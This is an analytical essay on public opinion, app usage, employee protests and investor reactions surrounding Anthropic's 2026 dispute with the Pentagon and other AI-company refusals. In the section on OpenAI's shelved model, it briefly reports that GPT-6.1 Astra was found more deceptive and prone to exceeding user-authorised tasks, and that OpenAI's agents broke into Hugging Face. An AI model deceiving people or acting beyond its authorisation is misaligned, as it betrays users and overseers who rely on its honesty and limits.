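| Whether the government may force unrestricted access to AI for military operations | 53% | — | Demand Progress |
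| Whether companies may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or must give the military full access | 53% | 29% | ITIF |
| The military's use of AI to select targets | 51% | 36% | Quinnipiac University |
| Anthropic's position or Hegseth's | 47% | 31% | Change Research |
| The military's use of AI in surveillance "for security purposes" | 44% | 45% | Quinnipiac University |

The results in this table vary with the subject and wording of the question, so anyone could pick a number to suit an argument. Morning Consult found much more support for companies setting limits before it told respondents what the military would lose. Data for Progress asked the same people two similar questions, and support for a limit was 13 points higher when the subject was Americans' personal data than when it was military operations. Answers about surveillance are especially sensitive to wording. In the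 ITIF poll, 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and 30% called it necessary, but Quinnipiac, which described surveillance as serving "security purposes", found an even split.

The highest figure is the least useful, because a person could agree that human judgment matters and still side with Hegseth. The Pentagon's spokesman had said the military had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement.

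Change Research asked the most direct question about the dispute, but its wording probably helped Anthropic a little. The pollster told voters that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse and that Hegseth thought AI companies had a duty to support national defence "without conditions". It didn't mention the government's best argument, that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. In a separate question that included compromise as an option, 42% said the company should decide, 23% wanted the two sides to work something out and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology.

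Many of Anthropic's supporters in March may have liked its red lines but preferred that someone else set them. Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans from November and December 2025, in which only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, below the federal government's 20%. When Morning Consult asked in February whom people trusted most on such decisions, the military and AI companies got 14% each, and an independent review board got 22%.

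Republicans appear to have moved sharply within two weeks. On February 25, Republicans who had heard of the dispute were closely divided, with 44% saying it was necessary for national security to penalise Anthropic and 39% calling this government overreach. Trump attacked the company two days later. When Change Research later polled the public, 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth and 14% with Anthropic, while Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78% to 4% and independents by 60% to 17%. Zaller's theory that people take their opinions from political leaders predicts such a shift. But the polls are not a clean test of the theory, because Change Research made Republicans choose between a company and a member of Trump's cabinet, and it included people who had never heard of the dispute.

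In the ITIF poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that only 47% of 2,187 registered voters surveyed in mid-March had heard of Anthropic, compared with 74% for OpenAI. Yet nearly four in five voters in the Change Research poll took a side, so many must have formed their opinion from the description they had just been given, and a new description could presumably change it.

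### What later surveys show

No pollster appears to have repeated the February or March questions. The nearest substitutes are surveys that track how people feel about companies in general.

Morning Consult asks people every month whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, combined the answers for March and April and found that 73% had no opinion of Anthropic, 17% trusted it and 9% did not. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's net trust, meaning the share who trust it minus the share who don't, rose by 1.4 points, while OpenAI's fell by 2.2 points. Both changes are small, although the two companies were on opposite sides of a famous AI dispute that year. Google's Gemini gained 6 points without taking a stand.

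Anthropic did better in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies. In May, Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th. Republicans' and Democrats' scores for Anthropic differed by 1 point, while Republicans scored OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did. The partisan gap for OpenAI had been 1 point in 2024.

Anthropic divided the parties deeply in March but barely at all in May, most likely because the March split was largely about Hegseth. A Republican who backs the Secretary of War in a quarrel may still think Anthropic makes a good product, and he can give it a good reputation score without choosing between them. The people who know Anthropic well enough to rate it may also be less partisan about AI than the voters who first heard of it from a pollster.

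Both surveys predate the export controls, the leaked bill and the share sale. Any later fall in Anthropic's standing would also be hard to interpret, because Gallup (2026) found that opinion of AI in general had worsened among Americans, especially young adults, after two years of improvement.

### Downloads, uninstalls and QuitGPT

Claude became the most downloaded app on Apple's US App Store on Saturday, February 28, the day after the government broke with Anthropic. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) noted at the time that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

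The best daily figures come from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude's American downloads rose 37% on Friday and a further 51% on Saturday, so they doubled in two days. By comparison, downloads of Gemini, which had no part in that weekend's quarrel, rose 9%. On Monday, March 2, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time. Appfigures, another data company, put the day's totals at about 149,000 for Claude and 124,000 for ChatGPT, according to ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention*. Anthropic said that more than a million people signed up for Claude each day that week (Fortune, 2026).

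The most quoted number of the episode was a 295% jump in American uninstalls of ChatGPT on February 28, to about four times the previous day's level. Sensor Tower published only the percentage, so the number of additional uninstalls may have been small. It also estimated that ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% that Saturday but were only 2% below the previous week, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend decline. Users around the world rose by 3% on Monday, when ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

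One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% on the same Saturday. Reviews are a better measure of anger than of lost business, since a person can post a bad review and keep using the app.

The boycott campaign QuitGPT began weeks before OpenAI's Pentagon deal, though it is often described as a response to it. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traced the campaign to public records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a pro-Trump political group. At that time, organisers claimed 17,000 signatures. Their count reached 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026), and in March it passed 2.5 million.

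By then the organisers' count of 2.5 million included people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. In *Raving Against the Machine*, psstpsst later wrote that over four million people had cancelled, probably treating all these supporters as lost subscribers. Even if all 2.5 million had left, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.3% of its more than 900 million weekly users. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) called the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business", but acknowledged that it had made Claude known outside AI circles.

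Publicity of that kind may have helped Anthropic more than the boycott hurt OpenAI. Too few customers left to threaten OpenAI, but the company made a concession after a few days of protest from customers and staff. Altman apologised for a deal that had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI amended its agreement with the Pentagon.

### How much of Claude's growth came from the dispute

Both Sensor Tower's and Anthropic's figures show Claude rising in Apple's American app store well before Amodei's refusal on February 26. Sensor Tower estimated that it ranked 124th on January 28. EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* cites Anthropic as saying that Claude ranked 42nd on February 8, when advertisements mocking ChatGPT aired during the Super Bowl, and had been in the top ten nearly every day since. Sensor Tower's figures imply that it was outside the top twenty on February 22,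 so Anthropic's account may be overstated or may refer to a different chart.

Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of briefs on American app use, estimates that Claude's share of daily chatbot users rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March. Its daily users rose by 167% in a month. Tom Grant, Apptopia's head of research, thought this looked "like a step function, not a trend line".

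The earlier months make it doubtful that the refusal sped up Claude's growth. Apptopia put Claude's share at 1.5% in January, so it grew about 2.7-fold in February, a month that included only two or three days of the public confrontation. Daily users also grew about 2.7-fold in March. In proportional terms, then, Claude grew no faster after the refusal than before it. But growth usually slows as a product gets bigger, so Claude may have needed the Pentagon's unintended help to keep up the same pace, and monthly data can't settle whether it did.

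The daily figures are better evidence that the dispute brought people in, because no product release explains why downloads doubled between a Thursday and a Saturday. They are weaker evidence of why people were still using Claude in the summer. Its share kept rising, to 13.1% in April and about 17% in May, a larger gain than in March, although the Pentagon no longer dominated the news. Anthropic also announced Mythos in April, which made the company famous for something other than the dispute.

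Downloads then fell, though daily use did not peak until June. Americans downloaded Claude 7.4 million times in March and 3.2 million times in August, a fall of 57%, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). August's total was still above February's, at roughly 2.5 million. By August, daily users were 12.4% below their June peak, and Claude's share had slipped to 14.4%. Other chatbots were losing users too. Excluding Microsoft's Copilot, which was closing its consumer app, the category was 13.9% below its May peak. Claude's decline therefore looks more like part of a summer slowdown across chatbots than a loss of admiration for Anthropic.

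Few of Claude's new users seem to have given up ChatGPT. Apptopia reported that 65.8% of them also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January. If people had come to Claude mainly to punish OpenAI, that share should have fallen. ChatGPT's downloads also rose by 8% in March.

ChatGPT's share of American daily users had been falling for months. It dropped from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, and then to about 38% in April. On the web, Google gained the most. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) estimated that Gemini's share of visits to AI sites rose from under 9% to more than 27% between June 2025 and May 2026. Google accepted the Pentagon's any-lawful-use terms in April, so the people leaving ChatGPT can't, as a group, have cared very much about those terms.

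### How long political buying lasts

In July 2020, the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin food brand, praised Trump. Opponents called for a boycott, and supporters organised a "buycott". *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) tracked household purchases and found that Goya's sales rose by 22%, although calls for a boycott dominated social media. The increase reached 56.4% in heavily Republican counties and had disappeared everywhere within three weeks. The researchers allowed for seasons, prices, holidays and the pandemic's effect on food shopping, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?*

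The first-time buyers Goya gained during the buycott came from heavily Republican areas and soon stopped buying the brand, according to SciTechDaily. In heavily Democratic counties, a modest boycott lasted up to eight weeks, longer than the buycott. Latino households, Goya's most valuable customers, kept buying throughout.

Hou and Poliquin (2023), in *The effects of CEO activism*, studied chief executives who called for gun control after two mass shootings. Using location data from mobile phones, they found that visits to the companies' stores fell by 3%. Darden School of Business' *Take a Stand or Sit One Out?* reports that the drop was about 5% in the most conservative counties over four weeks, and that visits didn't change in the most liberal ones. The effect had disappeared by the tenth week.

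Bud Light is the main exception. In April 2023 the brand ran a small promotion with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and conservative drinkers stopped buying the beer. Within about two months, Modelo Especial had replaced it as America's best-selling beer. A year later, the three researchers who had studied Goya wrote in Harvard Business Review that Bud Light purchases had fallen by more than a quarter in the first three months and had not recovered.

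Part of the difference is that Bud Light offended many of its regular drinkers, whereas Goya's loudest critics were often people who bought little of it. Bud Light drinkers could also find a nearly identical beer on the same shelf at the same price, and their friends could see which brand they ordered. A boycott like this one continues after people stop thinking about it because they are used to the new brand and have no particular reason to go back.

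The Goya buyers had bought beans to make a point, and households that didn't cook with beans had no reason to buy more.

In April, half of the people who used AI apps only occasionally stopped using them within a month, according to Apptopia, but about 68% of the heaviest users remained as active and almost none stopped entirely. People who installed Claude in protest but rarely opened it had probably stopped using it by May, while those who began using it for work may still be using it, though no longer because of surveillance or weapons. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by releasing a feature that imports a user's saved memories from another chatbot.

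Defence contractors are more like the Bud Light drinkers. They were already customers, and competitors were ready to serve them. A contractor that has rebuilt its software around another model must pay again to switch back, so some might not return even if the legal threat ended.

We can learn only so much about Anthropic from this research because it is mostly about remarks. *Strategic CEO Activism in Polarized Markets*, for instance, drew on 1,188 social statements by the heads of 196 large American firms, and most such statements require little sacrifice. Anthropic's refusal led to lawsuits and rulings that repeatedly put it back in the news, which might prolong a reaction that would otherwise have faded in a month.

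### A short gain and a long loss

In an invented example, a stand brings a company 10 units of extra profit in the first week, and this gain halves every three weeks. Each week's gain is then about 79% of the previous week's, so the total never exceeds 10 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 48 units. The stand also costs the company 1 unit a week for 100 weeks, perhaps because a few contractors have left, for a total of 100 units. This pattern resembles a burst of downloads alongside a lost line of business.

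| Weeks since the stand | Total gained | Total lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 3 | +21 |
| 10 | 44 | 10 | +34 |
| 49 | 48 | 49 | −1 |
| 100 | 48 | 100 | −52 |

After ten weeks the stand would look like a commercial success, and the company would still be ahead for most of the first year. The loss is easy to miss because it never makes headlines, and in the first week it is only a tenth of the gain.

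The gain outweighs the loss if enough of the new customers stay. If 2 of the initial 10 units last for all 100 weeks and the other 8 fade as before, the gain is about 239, more than double the loss. The company would break even if about 5% of the first week's gain proved permanent.

Goya kept almost none of its new buyers. Claude had far more daily users in August than in February, so Anthropic may have kept well over 5% of those who came because of the dispute, but nobody has tracked those users to find out. Consumer apps are also a smaller business for Anthropic than sales to companies, which is where the designation hurt it. A million sign-ups a day, many of them for the free version, may be worth less than a few large contracts.

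### Petitions and resignations

Employees at Google and OpenAI reacted before most customers had heard of the dispute. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked the leaders of both companies to "continue to refuse" the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. The letter had more than 200 signatures on February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total was close to 900 by March 10 and eventually neared 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

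Signing required only a small sacrifice from these employees, and they could do it anonymously. Resigning required a much larger one, and few did it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy, according to Fortune (2026). By the reasoning of costly signals, her departure is better evidence of conviction than several hundred signatures, though it shows only her own.

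Google's staff had a second chance to object in April, when their own company was negotiating with the Pentagon. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of its AI researchers had signed a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Google signed the deal anyway and told employees that it "proudly" works with the military. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, counted about a thousand signatures by early May. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called it "shameful".

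In 2018, similar protests had ended Google's part in Project Maven. Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons why they now have less influence:

- Layoffs and the prospect that AI will replace engineers have made people more afraid for their jobs.
- After Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so staff find it harder to organise.
- Google never clearly announced the negotiations or the contract to its staff, and some didn't know that the letter existed.

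Google's managers also had a better excuse than in 2018, because most of their competitors had accepted the same terms and the managers had seen what the Pentagon did to the one that refused.

Comparing Google with OpenAI gives the best evidence of how quickly outside attention faded. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged Google's contract "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's, yet Google's provoked much less public argument. OpenAI had to apologise after signing within hours of the government's attack on Anthropic, but Google signed two months later without having to do so. A Google researcher suspected the company of hoping that "people have moved on and this is the new normal".

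Research on employees suggests that a stand loses more goodwill among those who disagree than it wins among those who agree. In an experiment published in 2021, Vanessa Burbano hired workers online and told some of them their employer's position on a political issue. Those who disagreed put in less effort, but those who agreed did not work measurably harder. Wowak, Busenbark and Hambrick (2022) studied large companies whose chief executives had opposed a North Carolina law on transgender people's use of public toilets. Employees' commitment tended to rise where the workforce leaned liberal and fall where it leaned conservative.

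Anthropic's employees mostly chose the company knowing its views, so its refusal probably offended few of them. If Burbano's result applies to AI companies, the larger effect would have been at OpenAI and Google, among employees who learned that their employer would accept terms they had asked it to reject. But Burbano studied workers doing short online jobs, and an AI researcher with valuable shares and a long-term project has much stronger reasons to stay and keep working.

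Recruitment would be a good test, since applicants can easily choose among these companies. None of the three has published figures on applications, accepted offers or departures from before and after February. Until one does, only anecdotes support the claims that Anthropic's refusal won it better staff and that OpenAI's agreement drove good staff away.

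## Refusing commercial demands, and how investors respond

When an AI company refuses a commercial demand, it is usually weaker evidence of principle than when it refuses the government. Saving computing power or pleasing its lawyers is often a plausible motive for turning down ordinary business, but no sensible company would provoke a supply chain risk designation for either reason.

A refusal can work as advertising because customers who worry about AI may prefer the company that seems most careful. A company's lawyers can also block a product for fear of lawsuits, and the company can then present their decision as a moral one.

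Scarce computing power is harder for outsiders to notice. AI companies need enormous numbers of chips to answer their customers' requests. As an analyst said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, "If the compute capacity is not there, Anthropic cannot sell the intelligence." Suppose a company drops customers who pay it $300 million a year. If its chips would otherwise sit idle, it loses nearly all of that money. But if other customers are waiting to pay $280 million for the same capacity, it loses only $20 million, though outsiders hear about a $300 million sacrifice in both cases.

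Managers may sincerely believe in a principle that is also profitable. White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* quotes a commentary arguing that Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company really believes them, although outsiders see "a bizarre combination of cynicism and naiveté". If that is right, it is more useful to ask what Anthropic's managers would have done if the refusal had brought them nothing than to ask whether they are sincere.

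### Advertising in Claude

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. It promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not influence answers or appear beside sensitive subjects such as mental health, and that advertisers would not see conversations.

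Anthropic promised the opposite on February 4, in *Claude is a space to think* (2026). Its example was someone who tells a chatbot that he sleeps badly. An assistant without advertisers would look for the cause, but one with ads also has a reason to look for something to sell him. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward a company for getting people to spend more time with its chatbot.

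Altman's best reply was that advertising lets OpenAI offer a good product to people who can't pay for it. He also accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to rich people. Someone who can't afford a subscription might reasonably prefer a chatbot with advertisements to a much more limited one without them.

The pledge to keep Claude free of ads probably cost Anthropic very little at first. Axios credited the company's lead over its competitors largely to its early focus on business customers, who pay for Claude directly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, so advertising would have had to earn $168 million that quarter to add 1%. The pledge also gave Anthropic the theme of its Super Bowl campaign, and Claude climbed the app charts in the weeks before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms.

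There is no sign that Anthropic has broken the pledge, but keeping it has become more expensive. Claude's share of Americans' daily chatbot use more than tripled between February and August, and a larger audience is worth more to advertisers. Anthropic also promised to explain its reasons openly if it ever needed to reconsider, so a reversal with an explanation would embarrass the company but wouldn't break the letter of its promise.

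### Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already refused to serve users in China, but Chinese companies could still buy Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) ended this by barring any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic doesn't sell, including China. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help build competing models.

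An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times at the time that the company would lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei later put the loss at several hundred million. Anthropic had reported annualised revenue of more than $5 billion that August, so losing $300 million a year would have been about 6% of its sales. As a share of sales, that is more than eight times the loss from giving up the Pentagon agreement.

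The net cost was probably smaller. Anthropic was short of computing power and had begun in late August to impose weekly limits on its heaviest subscribers, so it could presumably sell some of the freed capacity to other customers. It also had commercial reasons to keep Claude away from Chinese developers. *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that outsiders had tried to copy its models, partly by sending them systematic queries, and that such copying could help competitors launch similar products more cheaply. The law was tightening too. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts the transfer of certain data to partners, suppliers and investors with links to China.

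The refusal also matched opinion in Washington, where hostility to China is one of the few positions both parties share. Amodei cited the refusal in his February statement as proof that Anthropic defends American interests. That argument didn't persuade Hegseth. At least one researcher, Yao Shunyu, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, and wrote that he did so partly because he strongly disagreed with the company's statements about China.

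The restriction still appears to be in force, though Anthropic can't enforce it perfectly. Zhou reports that the company has disclosed lapses in its export compliance and told investors that third parties have bypassed its controls. Anthropic also expects that new rules could limit its business with customers linked to China. If the government made the restriction compulsory, Anthropic's compliance would then be evidence only that it obeys the law.

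### Nine weeks without a public Mythos

From April 7, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, for defensive work on their own software. On June 2, it extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some that run power, water and healthcare systems (eido-askayo, 2026, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). A week later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, to everyone.

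Ordinary customers would certainly have paid for the best available model during those nine weeks. Anthropic expected many competitors to have models as capable within 6 to 12 months. If so, it didn't sell its best product to the public for between a sixth and a third of the time it was ahead. Nobody outside the company can calculate how much revenue it gave up, partly because some of the selected organisations were paying customers.

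Cynics had good reason to suspect marketing, since a company that calls its product too powerful to sell is also advertising it. The research group Epoch AI checked the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic hadn't invented the danger, but a true warning can still be good publicity, and this one made the company famous among people who had never written code.

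A shortage of computing power is the better rival explanation. If Anthropic could not have served a large and expensive model to millions of people in April, it lost much less by waiting. Its choice of customers counts somewhat against this explanation, because a company only rationing scarce chips would have sold access to whoever paid the most. Anthropic chose defenders of critical software, who were not obviously the highest bidders, although many are large firms whose goodwill it would want anyway.

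The reaction was unusually strong for a product most people couldn't buy. Officials who had dismissed AI's national security risks began to take them seriously. In June, the government forced Fable 5 offline despite Anthropic's caution in April.

Whether Anthropic kept this stand depends on how one judges the safeguards. In April it said it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it could do so safely, so the June release did not break a promise. But researchers at Amazon got past the new safeguards within days. This could mean that Anthropic released the model too early, or that no developer can meet a stricter standard. The company has kept separate Mythos versions for trusted partners, and in November it announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together.

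### OpenAI's shelved model

On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users authorised.

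OpenAI faced considerable commercial pressure to release it. The company had gained ground during the summer, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter partly because GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI was already selling, was so impressive. By waiting, OpenAI lost the chance to extend its lead, but already having a strong model to sell made waiting easier.

Legal caution is a more plausible explanation here than in the other cases. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Florida was already suing the company over ChatGPT. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have given future plaintiffs strong evidence. Businesses also don't want an agent that ignores the limits they set, so even a company with no concern for the public might have decided the model was defective.

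Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra earned OpenAI little public credit. The New York Times reported the next day that the company had dismissed safety warnings, and eight state attorneys general sued it about two weeks later. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It has never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it made no public pledge about how long it would wait, so it has no pledge to break. We would learn more by comparing the two models' alignment results. If GPT-6.2 Astra passed the tests that its predecessor failed, OpenAI gave up about six weeks for safety, but the delay would mean very little if OpenAI had relaxed the tests.

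The four refusals differ most in how likely an unprincipled company would have been to do the same:

| Refusal | Likely net cost | Would an opportunist have done it? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising in Claude | Small at first, now growing | Probably, in February | Apparently kept |
| No sales to Chinese-owned companies | Up to several hundred million dollars, less whatever other customers paid for the capacity | Perhaps, given the risk of copying | In force, with some evasion |
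| No public Mythos-class model | Unknown; nine weeks of a short lead | Perhaps, if computing power was short | Ended with Fable 5 |
| No GPT-6.1 Astra | About six weeks' delay | Quite likely, after the July break-in | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra |

The ban on Chinese-owned customers is probably the best evidence of the four, because Anthropic gave up identifiable buyers indefinitely. But it is evidence of only one principle, since a company can care a great deal about keeping AI from China and much less about testing its own models carefully.

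### The May funding round

In May 2026, three months after the Pentagon blacklisted it, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts the company's valuation at $965 billion, including the new money. In February, investors had valued it at $380 billion.

It is tempting to conclude that investors rewarded the refusal, or at least forgave it. Straight Arrow News suggested in June that a premium valuation at the public share sale would show that the market prefers safety to speed. Revenue grew even faster than the valuation, however:

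| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 12 | $380 billion | $14 billion | $27 |
| Late May | $965 billion | $47 billion | $21 |
| November 18 | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | $22 |

The November revenue figure is four times third-quarter revenue, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives the valuation on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares the company may still have to issue.

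Between February and May, Anthropic's valuation rose by 154% and its annualised revenue by 236%, so sales growth is more than enough to explain the higher valuation. If investors had still paid $27 for each dollar of revenue, the company would have been worth almost $1.3 trillion in May, about $300 billion more than its actual valuation. Blaming that gap on the company's quarrel with the government would be as careless as crediting its refusal with the whole increase. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger, because it can't keep tripling its sales.

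Several other things changed in those three months. A judge suspended most of the government's measures in March, which greatly reduced the threat to Anthropic's business. Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Investors were also paying very high prices for AI companies that hadn't refused the Pentagon anything, such as OpenAI, which they had valued at $852 billion. To measure the refusal's effect on Anthropic's valuation, we would need to know what the same investors would have paid if Anthropic had signed.

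A private funding round is also weak evidence of what investors in general thought of the refusal. Those who considered it reckless could stay out, so only willing buyers set the price. Some of those buyers may have admired the red lines, and others may have seen them as a costly quirk in an otherwise excellent business.

### What Anthropic told investors in October

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26. In an S-1, companies warn buyers about everything that might go wrong, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding it. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

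Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic warned its public positions and its executives' statements had attracted "criticism from influential political figures" and might continue to do so. The company listed possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with employees' visas. It did not name Trump or his administration. It wrote that it expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking out about AI policy.

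On the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It added that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or ask for extra contract protections, and that its reputation could suffer however the court cases ended. It also warned that the government could impose export controls on its models again.

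In March, Anthropic's executives told a judge that the designation could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The warning to investors is vaguer. Anthropic had reason to stress the loss in court, since a judge is more likely to help a company that faces ruin, and to play it down to investors, who would pay less for such a company. The facts had also changed, because Judge Lin had ruled for Anthropic in August. Outsiders can't reliably tell how much the refusal cost until Anthropic publishes audited results that separate out the lost customers, which it may never do.

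These warnings could make another refusal slightly easier, because shareholders who lost money after a new dispute with the government would find it hard to argue that they hadn't been told of the risk.

Anthropic promised much less about what it would give up for safety. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) acknowledges that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance profit against its public purpose, but this duty doesn't set how much profit it must give up. Directors could weigh a safety measure that would cost $5 billion, decide it was too expensive, and still comply with the law.

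Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink their safeguards if Chinese models that answer almost any question began to win customers. Ortutay also reports that Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund, and that the founders say they will give away 80% of what they own. Both are real sacrifices, but they concern how people spend the profits. A founder could keep his promise and still run the company as aggressively as any competitor.

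Mowshowitz read the whole filing and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". He thought it was trying to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. His evidence includes:

- Anthropic mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and impersonally, as a concern that people had raised.
- It would not slow its development of advanced AI alone. It would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of its own staff, but it wanted the rest of Amodei's proposals for pacing AI to apply to the whole industry.
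- Its central business plan was to have AI improve AI, and it warned that it would lose to its competitors if it failed to achieve this.

The filing looks evasive compared with what Amodei has said elsewhere. According to Nolan, he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic told investors only that some people believed sufficiently advanced systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. An investor could read that sentence as routine caution, but could not read a 10% chance of extinction that way.

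Some of the filing's vagueness comes from its legal purpose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to people other than investors, but securities law asks a company to describe the risks of owning its shares. Nolan, who compared the filing with those of ordinary companies, thought its warnings about catastrophe might be the wildest ever. Anthropic also has a reasonable argument for not slowing down alone, since its customers could move to less careful competitors and the world might be no safer.

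Still, Anthropic missed a good opportunity to make a commitment that would be hard to abandon. It could have told investors that it would delay any model that failed specified tests, however much revenue it lost. If it had later retreated, regulators would have asked awkward questions, and so would shareholders who had bought on those terms. A lawyer would probably have advised against such a statement for that reason.

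Its finances may also make future refusals harder. Mowshowitz estimated that Anthropic had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, roughly 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The company had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, so it could survive a bad year. But if a refusal drove away a tenth of its customers for several years, it would still owe the bills for computing power, and managers would have a respectable reason to give way.

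### What share prices can show

Economists use event studies to measure how investors react to news about a listed company. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then subtract that expected movement from the actual movement. The difference is the abnormal return. If a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, and the market falls 2%, we expect the share to fall 3%. If it falls 5%, its abnormal return is −2%.

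*Corporate Sociopolitical Activism and Firm Value* (Bhagwat et al., 2020) studied 293 occasions on which 149 companies took sides on a divisive political issue. Investors reacted badly on average, apparently because they thought the company was diverting effort from profit to something risky. But shares rose by about 0.7% when a stand closely matched the views of the company's customers, employees and political representatives, and fell by about 2.5% when it was far from them.

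By contrast, *CEO Activism and Firm Value*, by Mkrtchyan, Sandvik and Zhu, found that investors reacted positively on average to public stands by the chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, although the gain was well under 1%. The two results are less contradictory than they look because the studies covered different stands, and a chief executive who chooses his subject carefully may mostly speak when he expects approval.

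Another study is closer to Anthropic's case. *Trump Tweets and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Born, Myers and Clark, 2017) examined Trump's posts about listed companies between his 2016 election and his inauguration. Prices moved in the direction of his praise or criticism on the first day, but within five trading days the effect was no longer statistically detectable. Investors seem to have learnt quickly that most of those posts had no consequences. Trump's post of February 27, 2026 was different because it ordered federal agencies to stop buying from Anthropic.

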